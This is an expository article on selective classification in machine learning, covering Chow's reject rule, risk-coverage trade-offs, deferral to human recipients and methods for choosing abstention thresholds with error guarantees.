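# Selective classification and abstention: when an AI system should withhold a prediction, and what happens to the person who gets the case

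## What it means for a model to withhold a prediction

In selective classification, a machine-learning model returns a prediction only when it looks reliable enough and abstains on the remaining cases. A classifier sorts cases into categories, for example by predicting whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a wildlife-camera photograph contains an animal. Ordinarily it returns a category for every case, even when its output is hardly better than a guess. The idea of letting it abstain goes back to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, and engineers long called it classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the present name in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, and "selective prediction" is a common synonym. They gave medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as typical uses, since people in those fields can sometimes accept partial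 answers, or need a lower error rate than any model can reach when it must answer every case.

Most selective classifiers are ordinary classifiers with a confidence score and a threshold added. The score, computed for each case, ranks how likely the prediction is to be right. A common choice, described in Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (2025), is the probability the classifier gives to its top category. If a network gives pneumonia 0.93 and no pneumonia 0.07, the score is 0.93. The model abstains when the score is below the threshold. Developers usually set the threshold on labelled cases kept out of training, because scores on the training cases tend to make the model look better than it is. To withhold predictions on one case in five, they set it at the score below which a fifth of the held-out cases fall.

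A prediction can be doubtful because the case lies close to the border between two categories, where even a good classifier will sometimes err, or because the case resembles nothing in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the second situation separately, as novelty rejection, and mention a medical model that abstains for patients younger than any in its training set. The probability of the top category may not reveal such cases, because an unfamiliar input can still lie far from the border.

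Some developers train the model itself to abstain instead of placing a threshold on top of it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the two approaches in language models and attributes most of the apparent advantage of trained abstention to better answers. It found that the trained models improved much less at choosing which questions to decline.

Two figures describe a selective classifier. Coverage is the share of all cases that it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure, an error in a prediction the system has let through. A low selective risk means little without the coverage because, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, a model that rejects every case has zero risk. Developers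 therefore plot risk against coverage in a risk-coverage curve. They can set a maximum error rate, say 2%, and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or set the coverage and look for the lowest error rate.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its developers then set a threshold that withholds predictions for the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores, including 70 of the 100 it got wrong. It now answers 800 cases, so coverage is 80%. The other 30 errors are among those 800, so the selective risk is 3.75%, down from 10%.

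In most settings, a person or system, called the recipient, still has to decide the 200 withheld cases. Team accuracy is the share of all 1,000 cases decided correctly once the recipient has finished.

| Who decides the 200 withheld cases | Errors on the 800 answered cases | Errors on the 200 withheld cases | Total errors | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model after all (no abstention) | 30 | 70 | 100 | 90% |
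| A recipient who is right on 90% of them | 30 | 20 | 50 | 95% |
| A recipient who is right on 65% of them | 30 | 70 | 100 | 90% |
| A recipient who is right on 60% of them | 30 | 80 | 110 | 89% |

The better recipient halves the errors. The one who is right on 60% of the withheld cases leaves more errors than the model would have made by answering everything. The selective risk is 3.75% with either recipient. Withholding reduces total errors only if the recipient is right on more than 65% of the withheld cases, which is the model's own accuracy on them (130 right out of 200).

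The same holds for any numbers. Write *c* for coverage, *r* for selective risk, *h* for the recipient's error rate on the withheld cases and *m* for the model's error rate on those same cases. With abstention the overall error rate is *cr* + (1 − *c*)*h*. Without it, the rate is *cr* + (1 − *c*)*m*. The term *cr* appears in both, so abstention reduces errors exactly when *h* is smaller than *m*. Selective risk, the figure that evaluations commonly report, drops out of the comparison altogether. (The count treats every error as equally bad and the recipient's time as free, which a hospital would not. Cost-based rules for abstaining put a price on such things.)

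It is easy to use the wrong value for *h*, which should be the recipient's error rate on the withheld cases. These cases may be hard for everyone. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment and abstains whenever it might be looking at one. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable prediction.

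*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy figures that indicate how far human and machine errors overlap on photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the images and the model on 97.2%, while an ideal rule that always chose whichever of them was right would have reached 99.4%. Both were therefore wrong on about 0.6% of images, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors were unrelated. The volunteers were right on roughly four in five of the images that the model got wrong, which is high enough to be useful but well below their overall accuracy.

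### Ranking and calibration

How accurate the recipient must be to improve on the model depends on how well the confidence score ranks the cases. If the score were random, the 200 withheld cases would contain about 20 errors, selective risk would stay at 10%, and the recipient would need to be right on more than 90% of the withheld cases. With a perfect ranking, all 100 errors would be among those 200 cases, leaving none at 80% coverage, and the recipient would need to be right on more than 50%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, treat perfect ranking as the upper limit for any selective classifier and measure how far real ones fall short of it. In the example, the shortfall is 3.75 percentage points of accuracy on the answered cases. Part of any such shortfall may be impossible to remove, because some cases are ambiguous given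 the evidence the model has.

Models with almost the same accuracy can differ a good deal in how many cases they need to pass to a human. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the AI company Scale AI, compared 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit cases, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for system and reviewer together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. These review rates are only as good as the model of the human reviewer that the framework takes as an input.

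A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 should turn out correct. Developers often improve calibration by rescaling the scores after training. But if the rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, the model still withholds the same 200 predictions at 80% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that this kind of calibration does little to bring a model closer to the ceiling, and that real progress requires scores that reorder the cases.

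A calibrated score is still useful because its average over the withheld cases equals the model's accuracy on them. The operator in the example could use it to estimate the 65% break-even before anyone had checked the answers, but couldn't tell from it whether the recipient's accuracy is above 65%.

### Where a withheld case goes

Sometimes nobody decides a case after the model withholds its prediction, and the answer stays blank. Suppose a model would answer 900 of 1,000 cases correctly but withholds 200 predictions, 130 of which are correct. That leaves 770 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 200 blanks. Whether avoiding 70 wrong answers justifies losing 130 right ones depends on how harmful a blank is compared with a wrong answer. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from mass spectra, starts from the view that in many applications no prediction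 is better than a wrong one. Even there, a laboratory can keep the withheld prediction as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to look at.

The case can also go to a second model. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a small device that runs an energy-saving predictor on most inputs and calls a more demanding one for the difficult ones. The same break-even condition applies, and developers can check it by running both models on the same labelled cases.

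An abstention is a deferral when the case passes to a named decision-maker, usually a person. Madras and colleagues argue that abstentions are usually deferrals in practice, because someone must eventually decide every case. They also prove that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to each abstention, is equivalent to assuming that the recipient does equally well on every case. Few doctors or judges do. A recipient may be better at some kinds of case than others, or biased against a group of people, and deferring more of that group's cases then exposes them to more of the bias. Madras and colleagues' method, learning to defer, uses data on the recipient's errors to choose whether the model or the recipient should decide.

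Abstaining because of uncertainty is different from a chatbot's refusal to help with something dangerous, though the vocabulary overlaps. El-Yaniv and Wiener, for example, summarised the traditional rule for uncertain cases as "when in doubt, refuse to classify." Abstention for uncertainty aims to get the right answer from somewhere else, or at least to avoid giving a wrong one. A language model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to answer correctly, but it declines because a correct answer could do harm. Neither a better confidence score nor a more knowledgeable recipient would remove that harm, and passing the request to an expert who then answered it would defeat the purpose of refusing.

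### The assumption about the person

The table above gave the human recipient a fixed accuracy, as much research does. Researchers collect decisions from people working alone and predictions from the model on the same cases, then calculate how the team would have performed if the model had answered some cases and the people the others. Bondi and colleagues define the combined system as one that uses the person's label if the model defers and the model's label if it does not.

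The calculation assumes that a person told that the model abstained decides as they would with no model present. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and test it with 259 clinicians. Bondi and colleagues, who also ran an experiment, had already noted that most earlier work either made the same assumption or treated the person as an ideal maximiser of expected benefit.

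Telling a person that the model has abstained may change how well they decide, because they then know the case was difficult for a machine. Bondi and colleagues point to psychological research in which people respond to how a task is framed, attend more closely when a task seems to demand it, and weigh the apparent confidence of others against their own. Closer attention might improve the decision, but a loss of confidence or a wrong guess about why the model abstained might make it worse.

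The size of such an effect matters most near the break-even point. Suppose a recipient working alone is right on 72% of the 200 withheld cases. A calculation from recorded decisions would predict 86 errors in total, compared with the model's 100. If the message lowered the recipient's accuracy to 60%, the actual total would be 110, and the organisation would have relied on the calculation to adopt a system that made more errors than the model alone.

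Kinds of evidence differ in how well they can test the assumption. Mathematical theory can show what follows from a given recipient accuracy, but it cannot supply that accuracy. Tests on labelled data measure the model's half of the problem, including the break-even, and involve no recipient. Simulations with recorded human decisions also measure how well people decide the withheld cases alone, but they rely on the assumption and so cannot test it. An experiment can test it directly by randomly assigning people to decide with or without the message, although people may answer a survey about invented or past patients differently from how they would decide with a patient waiting. Systems in use have real stakes and workloads, but they seldom have a comparison group that saw the same cases without the message, so even when results improve it can be hard to tell how much the abstention contributed.

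## The mathematics of when to abstain

The theory of abstention began with machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise could make one character look like another. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated each reading as a decision under uncertainty. He assigned a weight to each possible outcome (a correct reading, an error or a rejection) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In a 1970 paper, he worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters. The resulting decision rule is called Chow's rule, and its simplest form takes a few lines to derive.

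### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of *d*. For a given case, let *p* be the probability of the most likely category. Answering with that category is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is 1 − *p*, the lowest of any answer. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when 1 − *p* is less than *d*, and the two are equally good when 1 − *p* equals *d*. So the model should answer only when *p* is at least 1 − *d*.

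When *d* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If an X-ray has a 0.93 probability of pneumonia, the model predicts pneumonia because the expected loss of 0.07 is below 0.2. At a probability of 0.70, the expected loss would be 0.30, so the model abstains. *d* is the loss assigned to whatever happens after the model abstains. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of further medical tests and of transferring a caller from an automated telephone system to a human representative.

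If the penalty for abstaining is high enough, a model should never abstain. Suppose a wrong prediction has a penalty of 1. With two categories, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model would never abstain if the penalty for abstaining were above 0.5. With ten equally likely categories, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so abstaining is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.9.

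The penalty for abstaining, *d*, also limits the selective risk. Under Chow's rule, no answered case has more than a *d* chance of being wrong, so the error rate on the answered cases cannot exceed *d*. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a developer who knows the true probabilities could therefore control errors by setting *d* to the error rate they are willing to accept. The selective risk would usually be well below that limit, since most answered cases are less likely to be wrong than the borderline ones.

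Chow's rule is stricter than the break-even test for a whole block of withheld cases. When the model withholds 200 predictions, 70 of them wrong, it avoids 70 errors but adds a penalty of 200*d*, so withholding the block reduces the total loss whenever *d* is below 0.35. But if *d* is 0.2 and 40 of those cases have only a 15% chance of error, the model should answer those 40 and withhold the other 160, even though withholding all 200 is better than answering them all.

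### When one mistake is worse than another

A hospital would not give a missed disease the same cost as a false alarm. Suppose a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, a referral to a doctor costs 0.5, and correct answers cost nothing. Let *p* now be the probability that the patient has the disease. The three expected losses are:

- 1 − *p* for answering "disease", since the answer is a false alarm if the patient is healthy;
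- 10*p* for answering "no disease", since the answer misses the disease if the patient has it;
- 0.5 for a referral, whatever the value of *p*.

Answering "disease" has a lower expected loss than a referral when 1 − *p* < 0.5, which means *p* > 0.5. Answering "no disease" has a lower expected loss when 10*p* < 0.5, which means *p* < 0.05. The model should abstain when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.5.

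| Probability of disease | Expected loss of "disease" | Expected loss of "no disease" | Expected loss of referral | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.50 | "No disease" |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Refer |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.50 | 0.50 | "Disease" |

The model refers the patient with a 0.06 probability of disease, who almost certainly does not have it, but gives the patient at 0.55 an answer that is little better than a coin toss. A single threshold on the usual confidence score, the probability of the top category, would get this backwards because the first patient scores 0.94 and the second only 0.55. When some errors are more harmful than others, the model has to rank cases by expected loss.

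*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the thresholds for any set of error and referral penalties. If correct answers carry no penalty and every referral carries the same one, the lower threshold is the referral penalty divided by the penalty for a miss, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the referral penalty divided by the penalty for a false alarm. Raising the referral penalty from 0.5 to 0.8 narrows the referral band from 0.05–0.5 to 0.08–0.2. The band disappears once the referral penalty reaches the product of the two error penalties divided by their sum, here 10/11 or about 0.91. At any higher referral penalty, the model should always answer, with "disease" above a probability of 1/11 and "no disease" below it.

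Hu also shows that the costs cannot all be recovered from the model's decisions. A full cost table for two categories has six entries (a right answer, a wrong answer and a rejection for each true category), but the decisions depend on only two thresholds. Suppose a second hospital sets the cost of a missed disease at 4.6, a false alarm at 1, referring a sick patient at 0.8 and referring a healthy one at 0.2. Its thresholds are again 0.05 and 0.5. An auditor who saw only which patients each model referred could not tell that one hospital considers a missed disease more than twice as bad as the other does.

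### A cap on errors or a floor on coverage

Often nobody can say what *d* should be. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the example of errors and abstentions measured in different physical units. Errors might be measured in harm to patients, for instance, and abstentions in hours of a radiologist's time. Two other formulations do not need *d*. They choose a point on the risk-coverage curve by setting either a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage.

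Pietraszek's *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (2005) called capping errors "bounded-improvement" and limiting abstentions "bounded-abstention", though Chow had already considered minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate. According to El-Yaniv and Wiener, Pietraszek recommended limiting abstentions when a human expert with little time has to handle the rejected cases, and capping errors in medicine and quality control, where the user has a target to meet.

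Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of strategy solves all three formulations. It picks the answer with the lowest expected loss for each case, ranks the cases by that loss, answers those below some threshold and abstains on those above it. The formulations differ only in how they fix the threshold. Highleyman (1962) had already reported part of this equivalence, namely that minimising the expected loss amounts to minimising errors at a given rejection rate if all errors incur the same loss and all rejections incur the same loss.

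An exchange argument makes the result plausible. Suppose a strategy answers a case with a 30% chance of error and withholds an equally common one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the selective risk and leaves coverage unchanged, so the original strategy cannot have been the best, whether the problem sets a cap on risk, a floor on coverage or a penalty for abstaining. The best strategy must therefore answer the safest cases first, and the only remaining choice is where to stop.

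Suppose the 1,000 cases with 100 errors fall into four groups:

| Cases in the group | Chance of error on each | Expected errors | Selective risk if the model answers this group and all safer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1% | 4 | 1.00% |
| 200 | 3% | 6 | 1.67% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 3.75% |
| 200 | 35% | 70 | 10.00% |

An abstention penalty of 0.2, a coverage floor of 80% and a risk cap of 3.75% all lead the model to answer the first 800 cases and withhold predictions on the last 200. With a risk cap of 3%, answering the whole third group would break the cap, and withholding all of it would lower coverage more than necessary. The best strategy is to answer about 114 of that group's 200 cases, chosen at random, for a coverage of about 71%. Franc and colleagues need this random choice among patients with the same risk only when many cases tie exactly at the threshold, which hardly ever happens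 with finely graded scores.

The formulations share a form of strategy, but they can lead to different decisions when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the model above receives another 1,000 easy cases, each with a 1% chance of error. With an abstention penalty of 0.2, it still withholds predictions on the 200 hardest cases. Under the 3.75% cap, the easy cases lower the average risk enough for the model to answer about 88 of those 200, each with a 35% chance of error. The selective risk stays exactly on target, even though the patients in those 88 cases get much less reliable answers. A coverage floor has a different drawback, because a model tuned to answer only 80% of cases still abstains on a fifth of them when every case is easy. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider the question of which formulation is right ill-defined unless the application is specified, and this example supports their view.

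Developers who can set the threshold on labelled data need only a score that ranks cases by expected loss to carry out any of these strategies. Franc and colleagues call this a "proper uncertainty score". Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose the threshold from a finite sample with a guarantee on the risk. Applying Chow's rule directly, by setting the threshold at 1 − *d*, requires the probabilities themselves to be correct.

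Franc and colleagues note that, under a cap or a floor, the classifier's predictions on withheld cases do not affect the selective risk, so an optimal solution can contain any predictions there, however bad. If a hospital shows the doctor the withheld prediction as a hint, the optimality proof does not guarantee that the hint is useful.

### Abstaining where the surviving classifiers disagree

Chow's rule uses probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what guarantees are possible without them when the labels contain no noise. They assumed a collection of candidate classifiers, one of which is right about every case, though nobody knows which. Each training example eliminates the candidates that get it wrong. The model abstains on a new case unless all the remaining candidates agree.

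Suppose a blood marker is above some unknown cut-off in everyone with a certain disease and below it in everyone else. If the highest level among healthy people in the training data is 42 and the lowest among sick people is 47, only candidate cut-offs between 42 and 47 fit the data. All of them classify a new patient at 38 as healthy and one at 51 as sick. Some classify a patient at 45 as healthy and others as sick, so the model abstains.

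The answers are always right because the true classifier is never eliminated, so it agrees with every unanimous answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other method with the same guarantee can answer more cases. If another method answered a case on which two remaining classifiers disagree, the one it contradicted might be the true classifier, so the answer would not be guaranteed right.

The cost is coverage. For *N* candidates and *m* training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − *δ* the coverage is no lower than

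1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*.

With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and *δ* at 0.05, the model answers at least 92.8% of cases without error, and with 10,000 examples at least 99.3%. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the guaranteed coverage drops to about 30%. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whereas in ordinary learning it grows only with the logarithm of that number. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct cases in which no selective method with zero error can do much better.

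Most practical classifiers come from infinite collections, where the guarantee can vanish. For example, a straight line separating two categories in a plane can have any slope and position. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the two categories on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line somewhere in the gap. Each new point lies slightly nearer the gap than the straight segment joining its neighbours in the training data, so one line consistent with that data passes in front of the point and another behind it. These lines put the point in different categories, so the model abstains on essentially every new point, however many training examples it has.

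The arcs are a worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a useful coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the data come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The method is also practical for linear classifiers. The program adds the new case to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the categories. If a line can separate them both times, the model abstains.

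This kind of abstention has a different cause from Chow's. Without noise, every case has a true probability of 0 or 1, so someone who knew the probabilities and applied Chow's rule would never abstain. All the abstentions come from uncertainty about which classifier is right, and more data can reduce them. In Chow's setting, the probabilities are known and the evidence is inconclusive, so more training data would not help.

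A single mislabelled case can break the zero-error guarantee. Suppose the true cut-off in the blood-marker example is 45, and someone records a sick patient with a level of 46 as healthy. Only cut-offs between 46 and 47 then fit the data. They all wrongly classify a patient at 45.5 as healthy, so the model gives that answer instead of abstaining. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) extended the approach to noisy data by accepting a weaker guarantee. On the cases it answers, their model makes the same predictions as the best classifier in the collection, including that classifier's mistakes. Under certain conditions, the share of withheld cases shrinks as the training data grow. The exact method is computationally hard, so they tested an approximation.

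### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule handles ambiguity, where the same evidence fits more than one category. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity to two sources that more training data would not fix. The categories may overlap, perhaps because a feature that would distinguish them is missing. Or the chosen type of model may be too simple for the true pattern, as when it can only draw a straight line between categories whose boundary is curved.

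Unfamiliar cases, which call for novelty rejection, arise partly because a training set cannot cover every situation. Hendrickx and colleagues also list broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the classifier, and gradual change in the population as causes. Chow's rule can fail badly on such cases.

Suppose the blood marker is now noisy. Healthy people average 40 and sick people 60, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group and equal numbers of both. At a level of 50, the probability of disease is 0.5, and the model abstains if the penalty for abstaining is below 0.5. Then a faulty machine reports a level of 100. That is eight standard deviations above the average for sick people and twelve above the average for healthy people, so a real patient from either group would almost never have it. But it is much less likely in a healthy person than in a sick one, so the odds in favour of disease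 are more than 10<sup>17</sup> to 1, and the model predicts disease with near certainty.

The probability of a category given the evidence depends only on how well that category explains the evidence compared with the others. The overall rarity of the evidence cancels out. The probabilities of the known categories must add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these".

If the two bell curves held at a level of 100, "disease" would be the right answer and the model would have no reason to abstain. But the model fitted the curves to people with levels mostly between 30 and 70, and no data support extending them to 100. The method of surviving classifiers only partly protects against this kind of extrapolation. Classifiers that agree near the training data may disagree far from it, in which case the model abstains. In the noise-free blood-marker example, however, every surviving cut-off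 puts a level of 100 on the sick side, so the model doesn't abstain.

Developers therefore need a separate check on how unusual a case is. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a common design in which a filter compares each new case with the training data and passes only familiar ones to the classifier. Because the filter doesn't use the classifier's output, it can work with any classifier, but it normally cannot detect ambiguity. It also needs its own threshold, which *d* does not supply, because Chow's rule compares *d* with the chance of error, and nobody can estimate that chance for a case unlike any seen before.

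### What the proofs assume

The proofs for Chow's rule and related rules assume that the probabilities are known. Chow took the statistics of the printing noise as given, but Highleyman observed a few years later that the designer of a recognition system usually does not have them. A small error in an estimate can lead a model to answer when it should refer the case. If a patient's probability of disease is 0.08 and the model estimates it at 0.04, the model in the disease example answers "no disease" at an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a referral. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) reports experiments in which Chow's rule was inappropriate when the estimated probabilities were unreliable.

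Ranking can also fail. In *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error*, Franc and Prusa tested a common shortcut, using a classifier's highest output as its confidence score, on artificial data for which they could compute the ideal ranking. The shortcut came reasonably close to the ideal when the five categories formed round clusters but failed completely when the clusters were stretched. A score trained for the purpose could still approach the ideal on the stretched clusters. Because the data were artificial, these results show that the shortcut can fail but not how often it does.

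The theory also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose 10% of patients in the training data had the disease, and the model estimates a 0.6 probability of disease for a patient with certain test results. If the hospital then starts screening a healthier population in which only 2% have the disease, the same test results imply a probability of about 0.22. The model still estimates 0.6, so it answers "disease" when it should refer the case.

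Better estimation and regular checks can help with both problems. The penalty for abstaining is harder to fix because it stands in for the recipient's error rate. With *c* for coverage and *r* for selective risk, the average loss under Chow's scheme is *cr* + (1 − *c*)*d*. This is the formula for overall errors from the thousand-case example, with a constant *d* in place of *h*, the recipient's error rate on the withheld cases. But *h* depends on who the recipient is and which cases the model withholds, and it may rise over a long shift. Using a cap or a floor instead does not bring *h* back into the formula, because either one accounts for the withheld cases only by their number. The constant penalty remains common in recent work. *Learning to reject meets longtail learning*, for example, defines its problem as learning to abstain at a fixed penalty.

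The effect can be large. In the hospital example, where a referral has a loss of 0.5, suppose that the doctor who receives referrals misses the disease in one sick patient out of five but raises no false alarms. Referring a healthy patient still has a loss of 0.5, but referring a sick one adds a one-in-five chance of a loss of 10, for an expected loss of 2.5. The expected loss of a referral is now 0.5 + 2*p*, where *p* is the patient's probability of disease, and the range of *p* in which the model should refer shrinks from 0.05–0.5 to about 0.06–0.17. The original rule referred a patient with a 0.30 probability of disease, but that referral now has an expected loss of 1.10, compared with 0.70 if the model answers "disease". Methods of learning to defer make this kind of correction by replacing the constant with the recipient's expected error on each case.

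## Tests on labelled data: how well models pick the cases to withhold

Chow's rule assumes that the probability of each category is known. Developers of neural networks have to estimate these probabilities, or at least find a score that ranks cases by how likely the model is to be right. They then use labelled cases, whose correct answers are known, to check whether the model's mistakes get the low scores.

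### Where the score comes from

A neural network that classifies images ends by computing one number for each category. The softmax function raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the total, which gives positive values that add up to 1. If the numbers are 3.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fox", the softmax values are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05. The simplest confidence score is the highest softmax value, here 0.84.

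Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) pointed out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that this score can work even if the softmax values are poor estimates of probability, because a threshold needs only a ranking. They knew of no rigorous explanation for why it ranks well. But in a network that reads handwritten digits, they noticed that the neurons active for an 8 responded much more strongly to real 8s than to other digits the network had mistaken for 8s.

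Other scores come from an ensemble, a set of networks that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes two. One uses entropy, which is high when the networks spread their probability over several categories. The other averages each network's highest softmax value. As the paper defines it, this average can stay high when the networks disagree. If one network gives pneumonia 0.95 and another gives no pneumonia 0.95, the average is still 0.95. Training ten networks also takes about ten times as long as training one. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less computation, runs a single network several times on the same case with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies.

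SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, learns the score together with the classifier. A shared set of layers feeds three output heads. The prediction head chooses a category, and the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers favouring an answer. Training minimises the prediction loss on the selected cases and adds a penalty if coverage falls below a target. Without the penalty, the network could lower its loss by selecting only a few easy cases. The third head learns to predict every case, which keeps the shared layers from fitting the selected cases too closely. Developers have to train a new SelectiveNet for each target coverage, whereas a softmax score works with a network they already have.

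### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose a developer wants a selective risk of at most 2%. A threshold that gives 2% errors on the held-out cases may give more on later ones, because the held-out sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this. The developer sets a target risk and a small probability *δ* that the guarantee may fail. The procedure then works as follows:

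1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence score and place a trial threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. Find an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only *δ*/*k*, where *k* is the number of trials.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

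With 5,000 held-out cases, the search takes 13 trials. Dividing *δ* by 13 keeps the chance that any of the bounds is wrong below *δ*.

If the model makes no errors on *n* answered cases, the bound *b* solves (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> = *δ*/*k*. With *δ* = 0.001 and *k* = 13 trials, certifying an error rate below 1% takes about 940 answered cases without an error. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes about 9,500, so a developer with 5,000 held-out cases could not certify that rate however good the model was.

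Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories, and on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000. They set *δ* at 0.001, chose each threshold using half of the validation images, and measured the results on the other half.

| Task | Target risk | Coverage on test images | Selective risk on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
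| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, best guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, best guess | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |
| ImageNet, five best guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

In the last row, an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. The selective risk stayed below the target in all 38 tests that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported. Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as softmax on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, when only the network's best guess counted, its error rate at 60% coverage was more than 20%, compared with 10% for softmax.

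However, the bounds printed beside these results look too tight. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network made about 31 errors on the roughly 3,900 held-out images it answered. The formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5% for that many errors, but the table lists 0.99%. The low test errors are good evidence that the scores rank well, but meeting the error targets with 99.9% certainty would have required stricter thresholds.

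The procedure is still current, although the networks in these tests are long out of date. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, treats more recent methods of bounding risk from a calibration sample as extensions of the same idea. Pugnana and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 methods and found that it worked well unless the target was very strict. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common category. At that target, average error ranged from about a third of the target for the best methods to nearly three times the target for the worst. One possible reason is that the procedure guarantees the bound it returns, which can be well above the target if the scores rank cases badly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv warn in a footnote. A developer therefore has to check the returned bound before relying on the threshold.

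### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers often compare methods by the area under each one's risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A smaller area is better.

The area depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence score ranks the cases. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of cases and has a random confidence score has a selective risk of 2% at every coverage, so its area is 2%. A classifier that is wrong on 20% of cases but ranks them perfectly has an area of about 2.15%. The first has the lower, and so better, area even though its score is useless for choosing what to withhold. Rabanser and Papernot describe attempts to correct for this. One subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. Another measures only the ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly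 chosen wrong one. But improving that measure does not always lower the selective risk.

The area also gives a lot of weight to low coverage, where the model answers few cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* proposed multiplying the risk by the coverage before averaging, which gives the undetected errors as a share of all cases. The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose models A and B are both wrong on 10% of cases:

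| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: selective risk | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% | 10% | 3.8% |
| B: selective risk | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 4.4% |
| A: undetected errors, share of all cases | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 10% | 3.4% |
| B: undetected errors, share of all cases | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 10% | 3.2% |

A has the lower average selective risk, and B has the lower average share of undetected errors. These averages can help researchers compare methods in general, but they include thresholds that a given user would never choose. A clinic with enough staff to review a fifth of its cases should read the selective risk at 80% coverage from the curve, where it is 7% for A and 3% for B.

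### Newer methods against the simple score

Papers that introduce a new method usually report that it beats softmax. Pugnana and colleagues noted that earlier comparisons covered at most ten datasets and seven methods, mostly on images. They compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. Twenty of the datasets contained images and 24 contained tabular data, such as financial and medical records.

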